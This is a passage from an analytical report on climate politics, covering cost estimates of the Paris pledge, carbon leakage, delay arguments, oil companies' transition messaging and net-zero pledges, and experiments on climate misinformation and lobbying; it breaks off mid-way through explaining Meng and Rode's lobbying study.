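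Under the Paris Agreement, the United States pledged to cut emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. In the study's main scenario, the country meets that target and then continues towards an 80% cut by 2050, a goal of the Obama administration. The losses Trump quoted were for 2040, so most of them came from the later goal. For 2025, the pledge's target year, the study estimated a cost of $160 per household.

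Bernstein and colleagues also used "jobs" in an unusual sense. They divided the total loss of wages by the average income per job and called the result "job-equivalents", so their method would report lost jobs even if every worker took a small pay cut and nobody was laid off. They explained this in a footnote, which the president did not mention.

The main scenario gave industry, transport, electricity and the rest of the economy separate limits, and didn't let them trade. As a result, cutting one more ton of CO2 in 2034–40 cost $20 at a power station and about $2,000 in transport. The economists also ran a version that met the same national target with trading across the whole economy and some direct rules, such as efficiency standards.

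| Change from the forecast without new limits | 2025, separate limits | 2025, trading | 2040, separate limits | 2040, trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National output | −1% | −0.5% | −9% | −3% |
| Income per household | −$160 | −$1,250 | −$7,000 | −$2,400 |
| Industrial job-equivalents | −1.06 million | −0.2 million | −6.5 million | −1.74 million |

Trading cut the 2040 losses by about two thirds or more, though households did worse in 2025. In *Chamber Inflates Costs, Ignores Benefits of Climate Action*, the environmental group NRDC accused the sponsors of deliberately putting the strictest limits where cuts cost most. The Global Energy Institute defended the study for the Chamber in *Setting the Record Straight on the NERA Report*. The institute reasonably replied to NRDC that existing rules would deliver only about half the pledged cut, so further cuts would be needed. President Obama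 was also regulating one sector at a time, as the main scenario assumed. He did so because Congress had rejected a trading system, after opponents quoted Charles River Associates on its cost.

The economists said explicitly that they had not counted technologies still to be developed, other countries' pledges or the benefits of lower emissions. But they also left out the cost of storing more carbon in forests and of cutting other greenhouse gases, which made their cost estimate lower.

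The missing benefit can be roughly estimated for 2025. The main scenario cut 720 million tons of CO2 that year and reduced household spending by $25 billion, or about $35 a ton. The Obama administration estimated that each ton emitted in 2025 would do about $50 of damage worldwide. On those numbers, the benefit exceeded the cost to households, but it would have fallen far short of the losses the model projected for 2040.

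### Testing the argument

The case for waiting until other countries act has four steps:

1. Limits in one country cost jobs there.
2. Production moves to countries without limits.
3. Global emissions therefore do not fall.
4. So the country should wait until its rivals accept limits too.

The first step is true for some industries. In the main scenario of the 2017 study, American steel output falls by 19% in 2025 and cement by 21%, while wood products lose about 2% and carmakers gain. An average can hide the losses of some workers, such as coal miners in West Virginia. But the size of the loss depends on the rules, and allowing emissions trading reduces the estimated loss of manufacturing jobs in 2025 from 440,000 to 12,000.

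Output can also rise while emissions fall. At a U.S. Senate hearing, a senator who thought the Paris Agreement "would have stifled American growth" also reported that manufacturers had cut their emissions by 10% in a decade while increasing their value to the economy by 19%. Some of the cut may reflect a shift towards importing energy-intensive goods, which is discussed in the second step.

Economists call this movement "leakage" and measure it as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. It happens because factories lose business to competitors that pay nothing for carbon, and because when one country burns less fuel, the world price drops and others burn more. Bernstein and colleagues put leakage at 5% for paper and about 35% for steel in 2025. Even in steel, they projected that American production would fall mostly because the country would be poorer and buy less steel,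 rather than because production would move abroad. By 2034–40, production would be down by about $80 billion a year and imports up by only $10 billion.

The third step would require leakage of 100%, and even the opponents' own studies found nothing close to that. The global cut is

cut at home × (1 − leakage).

The 1997 campaign's website said that for every three tons rich countries cut, world emissions would fall by only two, because emissions elsewhere would rise by one. This offsetting rise is called leakage. The 2017 study estimated leakage at 33% in 2025, falling to 6% by 2040, assuming that no other country adopted new limits. The study still said that leakage "defeats the objective" of reducing emissions globally, although losing a third of the cut, while serious, would leave two thirds of it in place.

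Senators also confused leakage with growth that would have happened anyway. Wendell Ford of Kentucky said that developing countries would make up every ton cut in America "and then some". China was going to burn much more coal with or without an American treaty commitment, so American limits would not have caused most of that increase. An American cut would still have made world emissions lower than they would otherwise have been.

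The European Union has required power stations and factories to hold permits for their CO2 since 2005, and early studies found little sign of leakage. Those findings are limited evidence, because the EU gave factories that faced foreign competition most of their permits free. The EU is now replacing free permits with a border charge. From January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser and a few other goods owe a payment for the CO2 released in making them. If making a ton of steel releases two tons of CO2 and permits cost €75 per ton of CO2, a European steelmaker and an importer both pay €150.

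The EU's carbon border charge doesn't help European companies that export, and it does nothing about falling fuel prices. Developing countries call it protectionism. The EU is also phasing it in until 2034, so its full effect on leakage can't be measured yet. But it gives governments an alternative to waiting for other countries to act. The EU deducts any carbon price the exporter has paid at home, so a foreign government can keep the money by charging for carbon itself.

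The last step of the argument rests on a real problem, known as free riding. Suppose ten equal countries can each pay 5 to cut emissions, and each country's cut produces benefits worth 10, spread evenly among them. A country that acts alone pays 5 and gets back 1. If all ten act, each pays 5 and gets back 10. But each country does best if the other nine act and it doesn't. Byrd was right that a treaty covering only rich countries would miss most of the growth in emissions, and China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006, sooner than the Senate expected. But every country can use the same argument to wait for the others, and if they all wait, none of them cuts emissions.

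People who demand that other countries join a climate treaty may want to solve this problem or to avoid acting, and one way to tell is by what happens once those countries join. Before the 2009 climate talks, The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* argued that any treaty exempting developing countries should fail. In 2015 China, India and nearly every other country made pledges in Paris. Biniaz notes in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* that the resolution had guided three administrations but apparently played no part when the Trump administration and the Senate considered whether to stay in the Paris Agreement.

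Opponents could reply that the pledges were too weak to count. *The Paris agreement got the logic of climate action all wrong*, a 2017 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, objected that countries could promise nothing and face no consequences for falling short. That is a fair description of the agreement, and such weak terms were part of what it took to get everyone to join. Kyoto had binding targets and penalties, and Browne (2025), in *The Paris Agreement’s weakness is also its strength*, considers them a large part of the reason it failed.

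## What took the place of denial, and what does "responsible transition" mean in practice?

Senators who opposed the Kyoto treaty argued that it would cost too much and that other countries would not cut their emissions. Lamb and colleagues list both objections among twelve arguments for delaying climate action. Oil companies also promised a gradual, "responsible" or "orderly" move to cleaner energy. This report calls such promises "transition messaging."

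### Twelve arguments for delay

| What the speaker implies | Arguments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't our responsibility | Individualism (people should change their own habits); whataboutism (others emit more); the "free rider" excuse (others will take advantage of us) | Nigel Farage, a British politician, said the country produced only 1.8% of the world's CO2, so closing its aluminium smelters made no sense |
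| Far-reaching change isn't necessary | Technological optimism; fossil fuel solutionism (the fuel industry will fix it); all talk, little action; no sticks, just carrots (voluntary measures only) | Germany's Free Democratic Party praised energy efficiency but refused to regulate how people behave |
| Action costs too much | Appeal to social justice; appeal to well-being; policy perfectionism (no ambitious policy that might lose public support) | Robert Jenrick, a UK Treasury minister, said an aviation tax would "hammer hard-working families" |
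| It's too late or too hard | Change is impossible; doomism | A New Yorker opinion article told readers to admit that they couldn't prevent a climate apocalypse |

Lamb and colleagues reply to Jenrick that a tax on flying would be one of the most progressive green taxes on consumption, taking proportionately more from the rich. Farage's figure may be right, but any small emitter could use the same argument. Fifty countries that each produce 1% of the world's emissions could all excuse themselves, though together they produce half. Industries also shift responsibility onto one another. A carmaker's board member wanted a carbon price to cover farming before it singled out land transport, while the Irish Farmers' Association suggested on Twitter that people start with cleaner cars.

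Many of the twelve arguments are sometimes correct. A technological optimist in 1997 would have forecast the cost of clean energy better than the American Petroleum Institute's economists did. A minister who fears a revolt against high carbon prices can point to France, where the government dropped a planned fuel tax rise in 2018 after weeks of protests.

Lamb and colleagues say that an argument becomes a delay argument when it misrepresents the choice, sets people against each other or makes action look impossible. Matching a sentence to their list of delay arguments therefore doesn't show that the speaker is using it that way. For example, the German economy minister Peter Altmaier defended a low carbon price by citing the government's responsibility for "social peace". Whether that was delay depends on whether he also tried to win support for a higher price.

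The list is also based on the assumption that only far-reaching change is enough. Stern (2020) pointed out in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* that supporters of climate action can delay it too, for instance by insisting on transformational change and rejecting smaller steps. A campaigner who blocks a gas plant because they accept only wind power may keep a coal plant running longer.

### What think tanks and bloggers argued

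Lamb and colleagues couldn't say how common each argument was. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, counted similar claims by machine in 255,449 documents published between 1998 and 2020. The documents came from 20 conservative think tanks, all but one of them American, and 33 blogs that dispute mainstream climate science. The researchers sorted the claims into five categories:

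1. Warming isn't happening.
2. People aren't causing it.
3. It isn't bad.
4. Solutions won't work.
5. Climate science and the climate movement are unreliable.

They first asked sixty students to label sample paragraphs, but the students agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would predict. Thirty volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths, did much better. At least three of them labelled each paragraph, without knowing who had written it. The researchers then trained software on these labels and ran it on about 4.6 million paragraphs. It marked 515,005 of them as making one of the claims.

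In the early years the think tanks attacked solutions and science about equally. After 2008, when Barack Obama was promising climate legislation, attacks on solutions became more common than attacks on science, and they remained so until the data ended in 2020. The claim that climate policies are harmful made up over 40% of the think tanks' claims in the second quarter of 2009, as the House of Representatives prepared to pass its cap-and-trade bill. Claims that clean energy won't work reached their highest share in the second quarter of 2020, after years of falling prices for wind and solar power.

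Attacks on science remained the largest category on the blogs throughout. Around 2005, the think tanks' attacks shifted from questioning data and models towards accusing scientists and campaigners of alarmism, bias or corruption. Claims that warming isn't real, isn't caused by humans or isn't harmful held steady or declined as a share of the total.

The software made mistakes, but they probably don't explain the shift. In tests, it was right 86% of the time when it labelled a paragraph an attack on solutions. But it found only 64% of such attacks, compared with 75% of attacks on science, so it probably understated how much the think tanks wrote about solutions. A more serious limitation is that some claims in the fourth category are reasonable. One is that carbon capture is unproven, which the researchers acknowledge environmentalists say too.

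They also compared the claims of 14 think tanks with their funding from 2003 to 2010. Think tanks that got a larger share of their money from ten well-connected donors, including the Koch foundations and the ExxonMobil Foundation, attacked science relatively more and solutions relatively less. This is only a correlation among 14 organisations, but it does not support the idea that these donors led the shift from attacking science to attacking solutions.

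### Official doubt in 2025 and 2026

Denial has not ended, and in the United States it has regained official support. *Foundations of climate change denial* (2025), a review, concludes that older forms of denial "remain prominent" while adapting to new evidence and policies. *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* (2026) reports a rise in contrarian speech in the US Congress. Its method builds on one Coan and colleagues used that counts attacks on climate policy as well as on science, so the rise does not necessarily mean that more politicians deny warming.

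In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a review of climate science by five researchers known for criticising the mainstream view. They accepted that CO2 warms the planet, but argued that the warming would do less economic damage than commonly believed and that aggressive emissions cuts might be misdirected. In Coan and colleagues' terms, the review combined "it isn't bad" with "solutions won't work".

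At the same time, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding", the formal conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding was the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. The agency finalized the repeal in February 2026, arguing mainly that the law had never given it the power to set such limits, and opponents challenged the decision in court. By 2025 the government itself was publishing the kind of doubt that companies had paid for in the 1990s in the hope of influencing it.

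### The language of transition

By then, the large oil companies' own statements had changed. BP's "Know your carbon footprint" campaign gave people what it called "a fun way to think about reducing" their emissions, and let them share a pledge to do so. Drivers do choose how far to drive. Lamb and colleagues don't dismiss individual action, but they want people to see it as a way to build pressure for regulation.

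In 2021, Democrats in the US Congress began an investigation that produced evidence of how companies chose their words. They obtained internal files by subpoena from BP, Shell, Chevron, ExxonMobil and two trade associations, and described them in the House Oversight Committee Democrats and Senate Budget Committee's *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak* (2024). According to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Holding Big Oil Accountable for Climate Costs*, the work draws on more than 4,500 previously unpublished documents. The selection is incomplete because the companies withheld or blacked out thousands of documents, and their political opponents chose which of the rest to quote.

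One file is a draft, apparently from 2021, of how BP should talk about "greening" companies. Someone at BP suggested replacing "in a crisis" with "to meet a tough challenge". The commenter worried that if BP spoke of a crisis, "we risk putting pressure on ourselves", because people would ask why BP wasn't doing more, but also that avoiding the word might exclude BP from the conversation. BP's consultants tested the company's story on focus groups the same year and told BP that one investment in cleaner energy wouldn't convince anyone. People wanted sustained spending and clear reporting against goals, the consultants said.

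"Orderly" and "pragmatic" are useful words for a company in this position because almost everyone wants what they describe. Lamb and colleagues themselves use the phrase "orderly transition" when they answer the claim that giving up fossil fuels would cause starvation. But the words don't specify a date or an amount. Days after the 2016 US election, a Shell media manager set out to "soften" the company's language on methane, a potent greenhouse gas, to avoid upsetting the incoming Trump administration. Shell settled on "a pragmatic approach" that combined incentives, technology and best practices, a list that doesn't mention regulation.

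Some executives now prefer the term "energy addition", meaning that wind and solar power will add to oil and gas rather than replace them. This fairly describes most of the past two decades, when renewable energy and fossil fuels both grew, but as a plan it conflicts with any fixed carbon budget.

### Supporting a carbon tax

A carbon tax charges for each ton of CO2, and many economists consider it the cheapest way to cut emissions. ExxonMobil has supported some form of carbon pricing since at least 2009. In 2021, one of its lobbyists was caught on camera saying that a carbon tax would never happen and that support for it was a public relations ploy to stall more serious measures. ExxonMobil's chief executive disowned the remarks. One lobbyist's remarks are weak evidence of a company's strategy, but a company that expects a tax to fail can support it without expecting to pay it.

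An internal BP email described a different advantage. Its author feared that the EPA would eventually set emissions rules for oil refineries, and wrote that "we could avoid that rule with a carbon tax". The author added that the tax was less valuable to BP for the time being, because the Trump administration wasn't going to write such a rule. This suggests that BP might have accepted a real tax, at least to avoid regulation it liked less. Oil companies in one campaign for a US carbon tax also debated a clause that would have protected them from liability for climate damage.

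Washington state's 2018 vote on a carbon charge tested the companies' support for carbon pricing. A Shell media manager wrote that the company had wanted to remain "a global champion for a carbon price while appearing neutral" on the vote. Then the public learned that money Shell had given to the Western States Petroleum Association was going to the campaign against the charge. Shell had to acknowledge this and promised to give that campaign nothing more. People in the company believed the measure was flawed, and somebody who favours carbon taxes can honestly oppose a bad one. But Shell hadn't made that case to voters, and had planned to say that it was leaving the decision to them.

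The pattern was similar for methane. In 2017 the American Petroleum Institute started a voluntary programme to reduce leaks. One aim, according to a planning document, was to "stave off future regulation". In 2019 a BP executive heard the head of the EPA explain the legal theory for ending direct regulation of methane and commented that it was "aligned with our thinking but probably the first time it was said in public?" When the agency completed the rollback a year later, BP said it respectfully disagreed. BP may have changed its mind during that year, but it had also lobbied against the rules in 2017.

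### Gas as a bridge

Oil companies have promoted natural gas as a "bridge fuel" that can replace coal until renewable energy is ready. A sound argument for this is that a gas power station emits roughly half as much CO2 as a coal station for the same electricity, and much less soot and sulphur.

However, natural gas is mostly methane, which traps about 84 times as much heat as the same weight of CO2 over twenty years. Burning 100 tonnes of methane releases 275 tonnes of CO2. If coal would have released 550 tonnes, switching to gas saves 275. But leaking 3.3 tonnes of methane on the way to the power station has the same effect over twenty years as

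3.3 × 84 ≈ 277 tonnes of CO2.

A leak of about 3% therefore cancels the saving for the first two decades. To cancel it over a century, the leak would have to be considerably larger, because methane breaks down in the air much faster than CO2 does. The calculation excludes the methane that escapes from coal mines. So whether gas is better than coal depends on how much methane leaks, and the companies measured this poorly. A congressional inquiry into ten oil and gas companies in 2022 found that none claimed to have its own annual calculation of its methane emissions.

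BP's staff understood that gas posed a climate problem. A 2018 presentation listed fifteen press articles about methane and the climate effects of gas, and proposed a campaign to present gas as "a friend to renewables", which would cost $1.1 million in its first year. The proposals included paying for research papers from Princeton University and Imperial College London. In 2017, someone commenting on a draft speech for BP's chief executive had also warned that building gas plants commits the world to emissions above the level consistent with 2°C, unless the plants capture their CO2. A bridge fuel is meant to be temporary, but in 2021 BP described its objective for gas as "an enduring role over the next decades".

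### Carbon capture and algae

Carbon capture means separating CO2 from the exhaust of a power station or factory and pumping it underground. It works, and some factories have few other ways to eliminate their emissions. But it adds costs without producing anything to sell, so a company has no commercial reason to do it unless a government taxes emissions or pays for storage. BP's specialists made the same point in a 2016 presentation, describing commercial use as "very limited" and calling for a robust carbon price.

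They also saw that carbon capture could help BP's main business. According to the presentation, it could keep demand for gas growing for longer. A 2018 briefing for Bernard Looney, who later became BP's chief executive, contained a calculation that capture would allow 59 more years of gas use at current rates, 29 of oil and 21 of coal.

ExxonMobil advertised carbon capture heavily, including with a series featuring children. Its staff advised against dwelling on how hard it is to capture carbon. The company estimated that reaching net zero by 2050 would require deploying the technology at 185 times the present rate. The congressional staff treat the companies' requests for subsidies as proof of bad faith, since they were making record profits. That goes too far, because if only one company paid for carbon capture, it would be at a disadvantage. The stronger criticism is that the advertisements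 didn't tell the public about the difficulty, the scale required or the need for subsidies.

ExxonMobil's claims for algae were weaker. Between 2009 and 2023, the company spent about $350 million on research into making fuel from algae and nearly $175 million on advertising it. In 2018 staff noted that the fuel was "still decades away from the scale we need", and according to internal talking points, wide use would take billions of dollars more. Company scientists may well have hoped to succeed, and research often fails. But few companies spend half as much on advertising a product they can't yet sell as they spend on developing it. BP, Chevron and Shell had also started algae programmes, and all four companies had given them up by 2023.

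### What a net-zero pledge covers

A company reaches "net zero" when it removes or offsets as much greenhouse gas as it emits. What this means in practice depends on which emissions the company counts. Companies divide their emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 emissions come from their own operations, scope 2 from producing the energy they buy, and scope 3 from everything else. For an oil company, scope 3 emissions come mostly from customers burning its fuel.

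ExxonMobil pledged in 2022 to aim for net zero by 2050 at the sites it operates. Scope 3 makes up about 85% of its emissions, so the company could fully meet this goal while selling as much oil as ever. Chevron's pledge covers less than 10% of its total. BP and Shell went further and included their products, but partly by promising to lower their "carbon intensity", which is

emissions ÷ energy sold.

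Suppose a company sells 100 units of energy from oil and gas, which emit 100 tonnes of CO2. It then builds wind farms that supply another 100 units. Its carbon intensity, or emissions per unit of energy sold, falls by 50%, from 1 tonne to 0.5, though it sells as much oil and gas as before and total emissions haven't changed. In 2020 BP promised to cut its carbon intensity by 50% by 2050. It also promised net zero on an absolute basis for its own oil and gas production, which a company can't achieve just by adding wind farms.

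In June 2019, eight months before the pledge, a BP climate policy official was more cautious, advising colleagues in an email that it would go "a bit too far" to imply support for net zero by 2050. The congressional staff conclude that the official didn't believe BP could meet the target. But the official's stated reason was that net zero would require policies that put some of BP's existing assets at risk, and the company hadn't yet discussed that. The email shows that the official understood the financial risk to BP, but it doesn't prove that the later pledge was insincere.

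The evidence about Shell is more direct. In 2018 one of its managers wrote that a think tank was pushing for net zero sooner than Shell found plausible, and gave 2070 as Shell's date. Shell later adopted 2050 as its target, but told investors that the date was outside its planning period. Few companies budget thirty years ahead, so this caveat is normal, but it means Shell had set no budget for meeting the target.

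### Words compared with spending

*The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (Li, Trencher and Asuka, 2022) compares what the four companies said, promised and did from 2009 to 2020. It counts how often 39 climate and energy terms appeared in their annual reports. It also scores each company for each year on 25 questions, 14 about pledges and disclosure and 11 about actions. A company gained a point for a step towards clean energy and lost one for a step away. The paper also examines the companies' production, earnings and investment.

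BP used words about transition 50 times in 2009 and 418 times in 2020, while Shell's mentions of low-carbon energy rose from 59 to 503. BP, Shell, Chevron and ExxonMobil all made more pledges over time, but in most years they scored much lower for action than for pledges. Chevron and ExxonMobil never scored above zero for action. BP promised in its 2019 annual report to shift investment away from oil and gas, in the same year that it acquired 58,000 square kilometres of new exploration area. Shell pledged to spend $1–2 billion a year on renewable energy from 2018 to 2020, but disclosed its spending only for 2020, when it was $0.9 billion.

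From 2010 to September 2018, clean energy made up just over 2% of BP's capital spending, 1.3% of Shell's, and about 0.2% of both ExxonMobil's and Chevron's. BP had the most renewable power capacity of the four, equal to about two large gas power stations.

Word counts show what a company wanted to discuss, and ExxonMobil's are unreliable because it mostly published short summary reports. The scores depend on what the researchers chose to count; joining an industry climate group, for instance, earned a point for action. The investment figures are better evidence, but they end before BP and Shell announced their net-zero goals, so they can't show whether the companies kept to them.

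Spending did rise afterwards. The congressional staff put low-carbon spending in 2023 at $5 billion for Shell (11% of its total spending), $3.5 billion for ExxonMobil (6%) and $1.5 billion for Chevron (4%). The totals include dividends and share buybacks as well as investment, which lowers the percentages. The staff took the figures from an article published in August 2023, so the figures must be partly forecasts. ExxonMobil's plan to invest up to $17 billion over several years came to between 14% and 17% of its capital spending alone. Such figures also depend on what a company counts as "low-carbon". BP, for example, has included convenience stores at petrol stations.

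ExxonMobil disputes that an oil company must shrink to take part in a transition. In 2020 it argued that if one company cut production, another would make up the lost output. Opponents of Kyoto made the same argument about countries, and it has the same weakness here, because other producers would probably replace only part of the lost oil. The disadvantage of cutting production alone is also a good reason for ExxonMobil to support laws that bind its competitors.

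### How the targets changed

BP had made the boldest promise, a 2020 plan to cut its oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. In February 2023, a year after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices sharply, BP reduced the planned cut to 25% and said people needed energy that was secure and affordable as well as cleaner. A year later its new chief executive, Murray Auchincloss, cited growing demand and said BP would increase production until 2027.

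BP then cut its planned transition spending by more than $5 billion a year, to at most $2 billion, according to Norman (2026) in *BP braces for hit of up to $4.5bn*. That is a reduction of at least 70%. BP plans to spend $10 billion a year on producing oil and gas, the shareholder group ACCR notes in *What investors should expect from BP's response to resolution 24*. ACCR also wants more information about whether that spending will earn an acceptable return.

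Shell changed course in the same period. In 2021 it had promised to cut its oil production by 1–2% a year until 2030. Sales of oil fields counted towards the cut, even though the buyers would presumably keep pumping. In June 2023 Shell said production would remain stable instead. That summer its chief executive, Wael Sawan, called cutting the world's oil and gas production "dangerous and irresponsible". In 2024 Shell weakened its 2030 target for reducing carbon intensity from 20% to 15–20%, and dropped its 2035 target of 45% because it was unsure how fast the transition would go.

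ExxonMobil had less to take back, because it never promised to produce less. In late 2023 it planned to raise output by about 10% by 2027. In 2018 the official responsible for its greenhouse gas policy had written that scenarios for 1.5°C shouldn't change the company's thinking about oil and gas production, since the world wasn't yet on course even for 2°C. ExxonMobil had given its shareholders much the same forecast in 2014. The forecast may be correct, but a company that invests on the assumption that the world will miss these targets makes missing them a little more likely.

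Higher energy prices gave all three companies a real argument about energy security, and also made oil and gas more profitable. BP's finances suggest that returns mattered a great deal. Morningstar's *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026) reports that BP's expensive move into renewable energy failed to deliver the returns it had promised and left it with heavy debt. Elliott Management, an investment fund that buys shares in companies to press for changes, took a stake in BP in February 2025 and pushed for more spending on fossil fuels.

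In October 2026 BP warned of a write-down of $3–4.5 billion, mostly on its transition businesses. A write-down lowers the value of an asset in a company's accounts. BP had forecast another of $4–5 billion in late 2025. These losses suggest that its pledges were more than words, because BP had bought real businesses, though it expected them to make a profit. Its plan to produce less oil was much closer to costly restraint, and BP began to abandon that plan within three years.

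Meg O'Neill, who became BP's chief executive in April 2026, has said she will make decisions based on value rather than sentiment or history. She will present the company's new strategy on 15 December. The Business Index's *BP’s Meg O’Neill Heads Into Her First Strategy Reveal* (2026) describes her choice as between buying back shares, producing more oil and gas, and building a financial cushion.

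## Did these campaigns change public opinion or policy?

A campaign can change what people believe without changing any law, and a law can pass or fail without much effect on emissions. The evidence is best for effects on beliefs, because researchers can show a misleading message to some people and not to others. The best-known estimate of an effect on laws covers company lobbying on a single American bill. Nobody has a credible estimate of the effect on emissions.

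### Experiments on beliefs

For *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) first asked 1,000 Americans to rate six common misleading claims about climate science. The claim that scientists don't agree was both the most familiar and the most convincing. The researchers then ran an experiment using the Oregon Petition as the test material. The petition's organisers claim that more than 31,000 American scientists have signed its statement that there is no scientific evidence of a coming climate catastrophe.

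In one study, 2,167 people recruited online estimated what percentage of scientists accept human-caused climate change, both before and after a test. Their average estimate beforehand was a little over 70%.

| What people saw | Change in their estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A word puzzle | +0.4 |
| A pie chart showing 97% agreement | +19.7 |
| The petition | −9.0 |
| The pie chart, then the petition | −0.5 |
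| The pie chart, a short warning, then the petition | +6.5 |
| The pie chart, a detailed warning, then the petition | +12.7 |

The petition cancelled out the effect of the pie chart. Overall, people who saw both did not change their estimates, which is enough for a sponsor of doubt whose aim is to keep the public unsure. Republicans who saw both lowered their estimates by 8 points.

Psychologists call the warnings "inoculation" because they show people a weakened form of a misleading argument before people encounter the full version. People given the detailed warning were told that the petition's signatories included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and that fewer than 1% of signatories had a background in climate science.

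However, the messages mostly changed what people believed about scientists. They had no notable effect on whether people thought the climate was changing, whether they blamed humans for it or how much they worried.

In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (2023), Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues did find effects on beliefs about the climate itself. They randomly divided 6,816 people into eight groups of about 850. One group read nothing. Another read twenty real tweets by opponents of climate action, ten classed as attacks on the science and ten as attacks on climate policy. In one, the writer dismissed the emissions of a single mine as insignificant and blamed China for most of the recent global increase.

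The researchers measured each effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ. The tweets made people feel less positive about climate action by 0.33 standard deviations, so the average reader felt less positive than about 63% of the people who had read nothing. Belief that the climate is changing fell by 0.19, and belief that people are causing it fell by 0.12. The effect on whether people expected bad consequences was too small to distinguish from chance.

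Readers also became slightly worse at telling true climate headlines from false ones. They did less (a drop of 0.24) of a task in which a tree was planted for each page they completed accurately. Tiredness may explain part of that drop, since the people who read nothing also didn't have to rate their feelings after every tweet.

Spampatti and colleagues call these effects strong. They are fairly small by psychologists' usual standard, in which 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, but they came from reading only twenty tweets. The experiment can't show whether denial or delay arguments changed beliefs more, because everyone who read the tweets saw both kinds.

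The other six groups each read a different warning before the tweets, such as one stressing the scientific consensus, the trustworthiness of climate scientists or the moral case for action. The warnings did almost nothing to protect people's feelings, beliefs or behaviour. Only a reminder to ask whether each claim was accurate helped people tell true headlines from false ones. An unplanned analysis suggested that most of the warnings had worked against the first tweet, so the protection may have worn off quickly. The most successful warning in the 2017 experiment had also rebutted the specific petition that people were about to read, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory.

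*Psychological inoculation against climate doom* (O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden, 2026) tested a warning about doomism, one of the delay arguments, in an experiment with 521 people using a simulated social media feed. People who had received the warning rated the doom-laden posts as more manipulative, by 0.68 standard deviations. That is a large effect, but a person can recognise that a post is manipulative and still feel hopeless after reading it.

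The International Panel on the Information Environment's *Information Integrity about Climate Science* (2025), a review of 300 studies, describes an attempt to repeat an earlier experiment in a different country. The repeat experiment found little or no effect from either misinformation by fake experts or the warning against it. Another study in the review found that exposure to misleading news influenced people's beliefs less than their political ideology or social background did. In a third, messages of denial lowered belief in human-caused warming, while messages supporting climate action had little or no effect.

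The panel is more confident in its summary than this evidence justifies. It blames misleading information there for a decline in public trust and weaker coordination on policy, but acknowledges in its chapter on effects that the influence may be more limited than people sometimes assume. The research is also geographically uneven, with 70 of the 300 studies focusing on the United States and only one covering Africa.

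Companies and their allies repeated their messages for decades, competing with news reports, environmental campaigns and people's own experience of the weather. The effects may have accumulated, or the effect of each message may have faded within days. Neither van der Linden and colleagues nor Spampatti and colleagues tested their participants again later to see whether the effects lasted.

### Party leaders and paid sceptics

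Republican voters in the United States have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s, even as the evidence has grown stronger. Critics of the industry attribute this to manufactured doubt. In *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018), the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula proposed instead that Americans followed their party leaders more than they followed the sceptics in the news. Few voters have time to study climate science, so they may rely on politicians they trust.

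Merkley and Stecula developed the idea in a second paper, *Party Cues in the News* (2021), in which they combined nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 and compared changes in scepticism with changes in media coverage. They argue that Democratic leaders unintentionally caused a backlash, because as Democrats took up the issue, Republican voters came to see it as the other side's cause.

*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) supports part of this account by comparing global warming and evolution, both of which many American conservatives doubt. If they simply distrusted science, following the news should affect both doubts similarly. But news consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, and had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Conservatives therefore seem to have picked up their climate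 scepticism largely from public debate.

Public debate includes paid sceptics as well as politicians, and counting who appears in the news doesn't show who persuades people. The Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, which pairs an essay by Merkley and Stecula with a reply by the writer George Marshall, includes the objection that a confident performer with a good story will always be more persuasive than a nervous scientist. In one study that the International Panel on the Information Environment reviewed, sceptics were almost as visible in mainstream media as climate scientists, which is roughly what the industry's planners wanted when they asked for "balance".

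The two explanations are also compatible, because politicians may have got their arguments from the industry and its allies. In the early 2000s the pollster Frank Luntz wrote a memo advising Republican politicians to question the scientific consensus. Companies and their allies also supplied politicians with cost estimates, experts and campaign money. If they persuaded a few hundred politicians, voters who had never heard of the Marshall Institute could have picked up its arguments from people they trusted. Merkley and Stecula's evidence is about who delivered the message to voters, so it can't establish who shaped it.

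Their account weakens the simplest version of the charge, that advertising and think tanks directly turned the public against the science. Some Republican voters would probably have reacted against a cause led by Democrats even if oil companies had spent nothing. The effect of party politics on opinion also varies by place. According to the panel's review, views on climate change follow the left-right divide in western EU countries but not in formerly communist ones.

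### What lobbying did to the Waxman–Markey bill

The Waxman–Markey cap-and-trade bill, which passed the House of Representatives on 26 June 2009, would have cut US emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below it by 2050. *The Social Cost of Lobbying Over Climate Policy* (2019), by the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, estimated how much company lobbying had reduced the bill's chance of becoming law.

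It is hard to tell from public statements what a company expects to lose from a law, because it may exaggerate its losses or keep quiet about its gains. Meng and Rode used market prices instead. Their method had four steps:

1. Find the odds. From May 2009, people could bet on the website Intrade on whether the United States would enact a cap-and-trade law by the end of 2010. If a contract that would pay $1 was selling for 50 cents, traders on average put the chance at about 50%.
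2. Identify the winners and losers. When the odds changed, the economists checked whether each company's shares rose or fell by more than the general state of the market would explain.
3. Match these stakes to lobbying. US companies must report what they spend on lobbying and which bills they lobby on. Those with more to gain or lose from Waxman–Markey spent more.
4. Estimate the influence of the spending. Meng and Rode built a mathematical model in which each company lobbies to move the odds in its own favour, and used the link between stakes and spending to work out how effective each side had been.

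The second step depends on a simple calculation:

effect of the law on a company's value = unusual change in its share price ÷ change in the odds.

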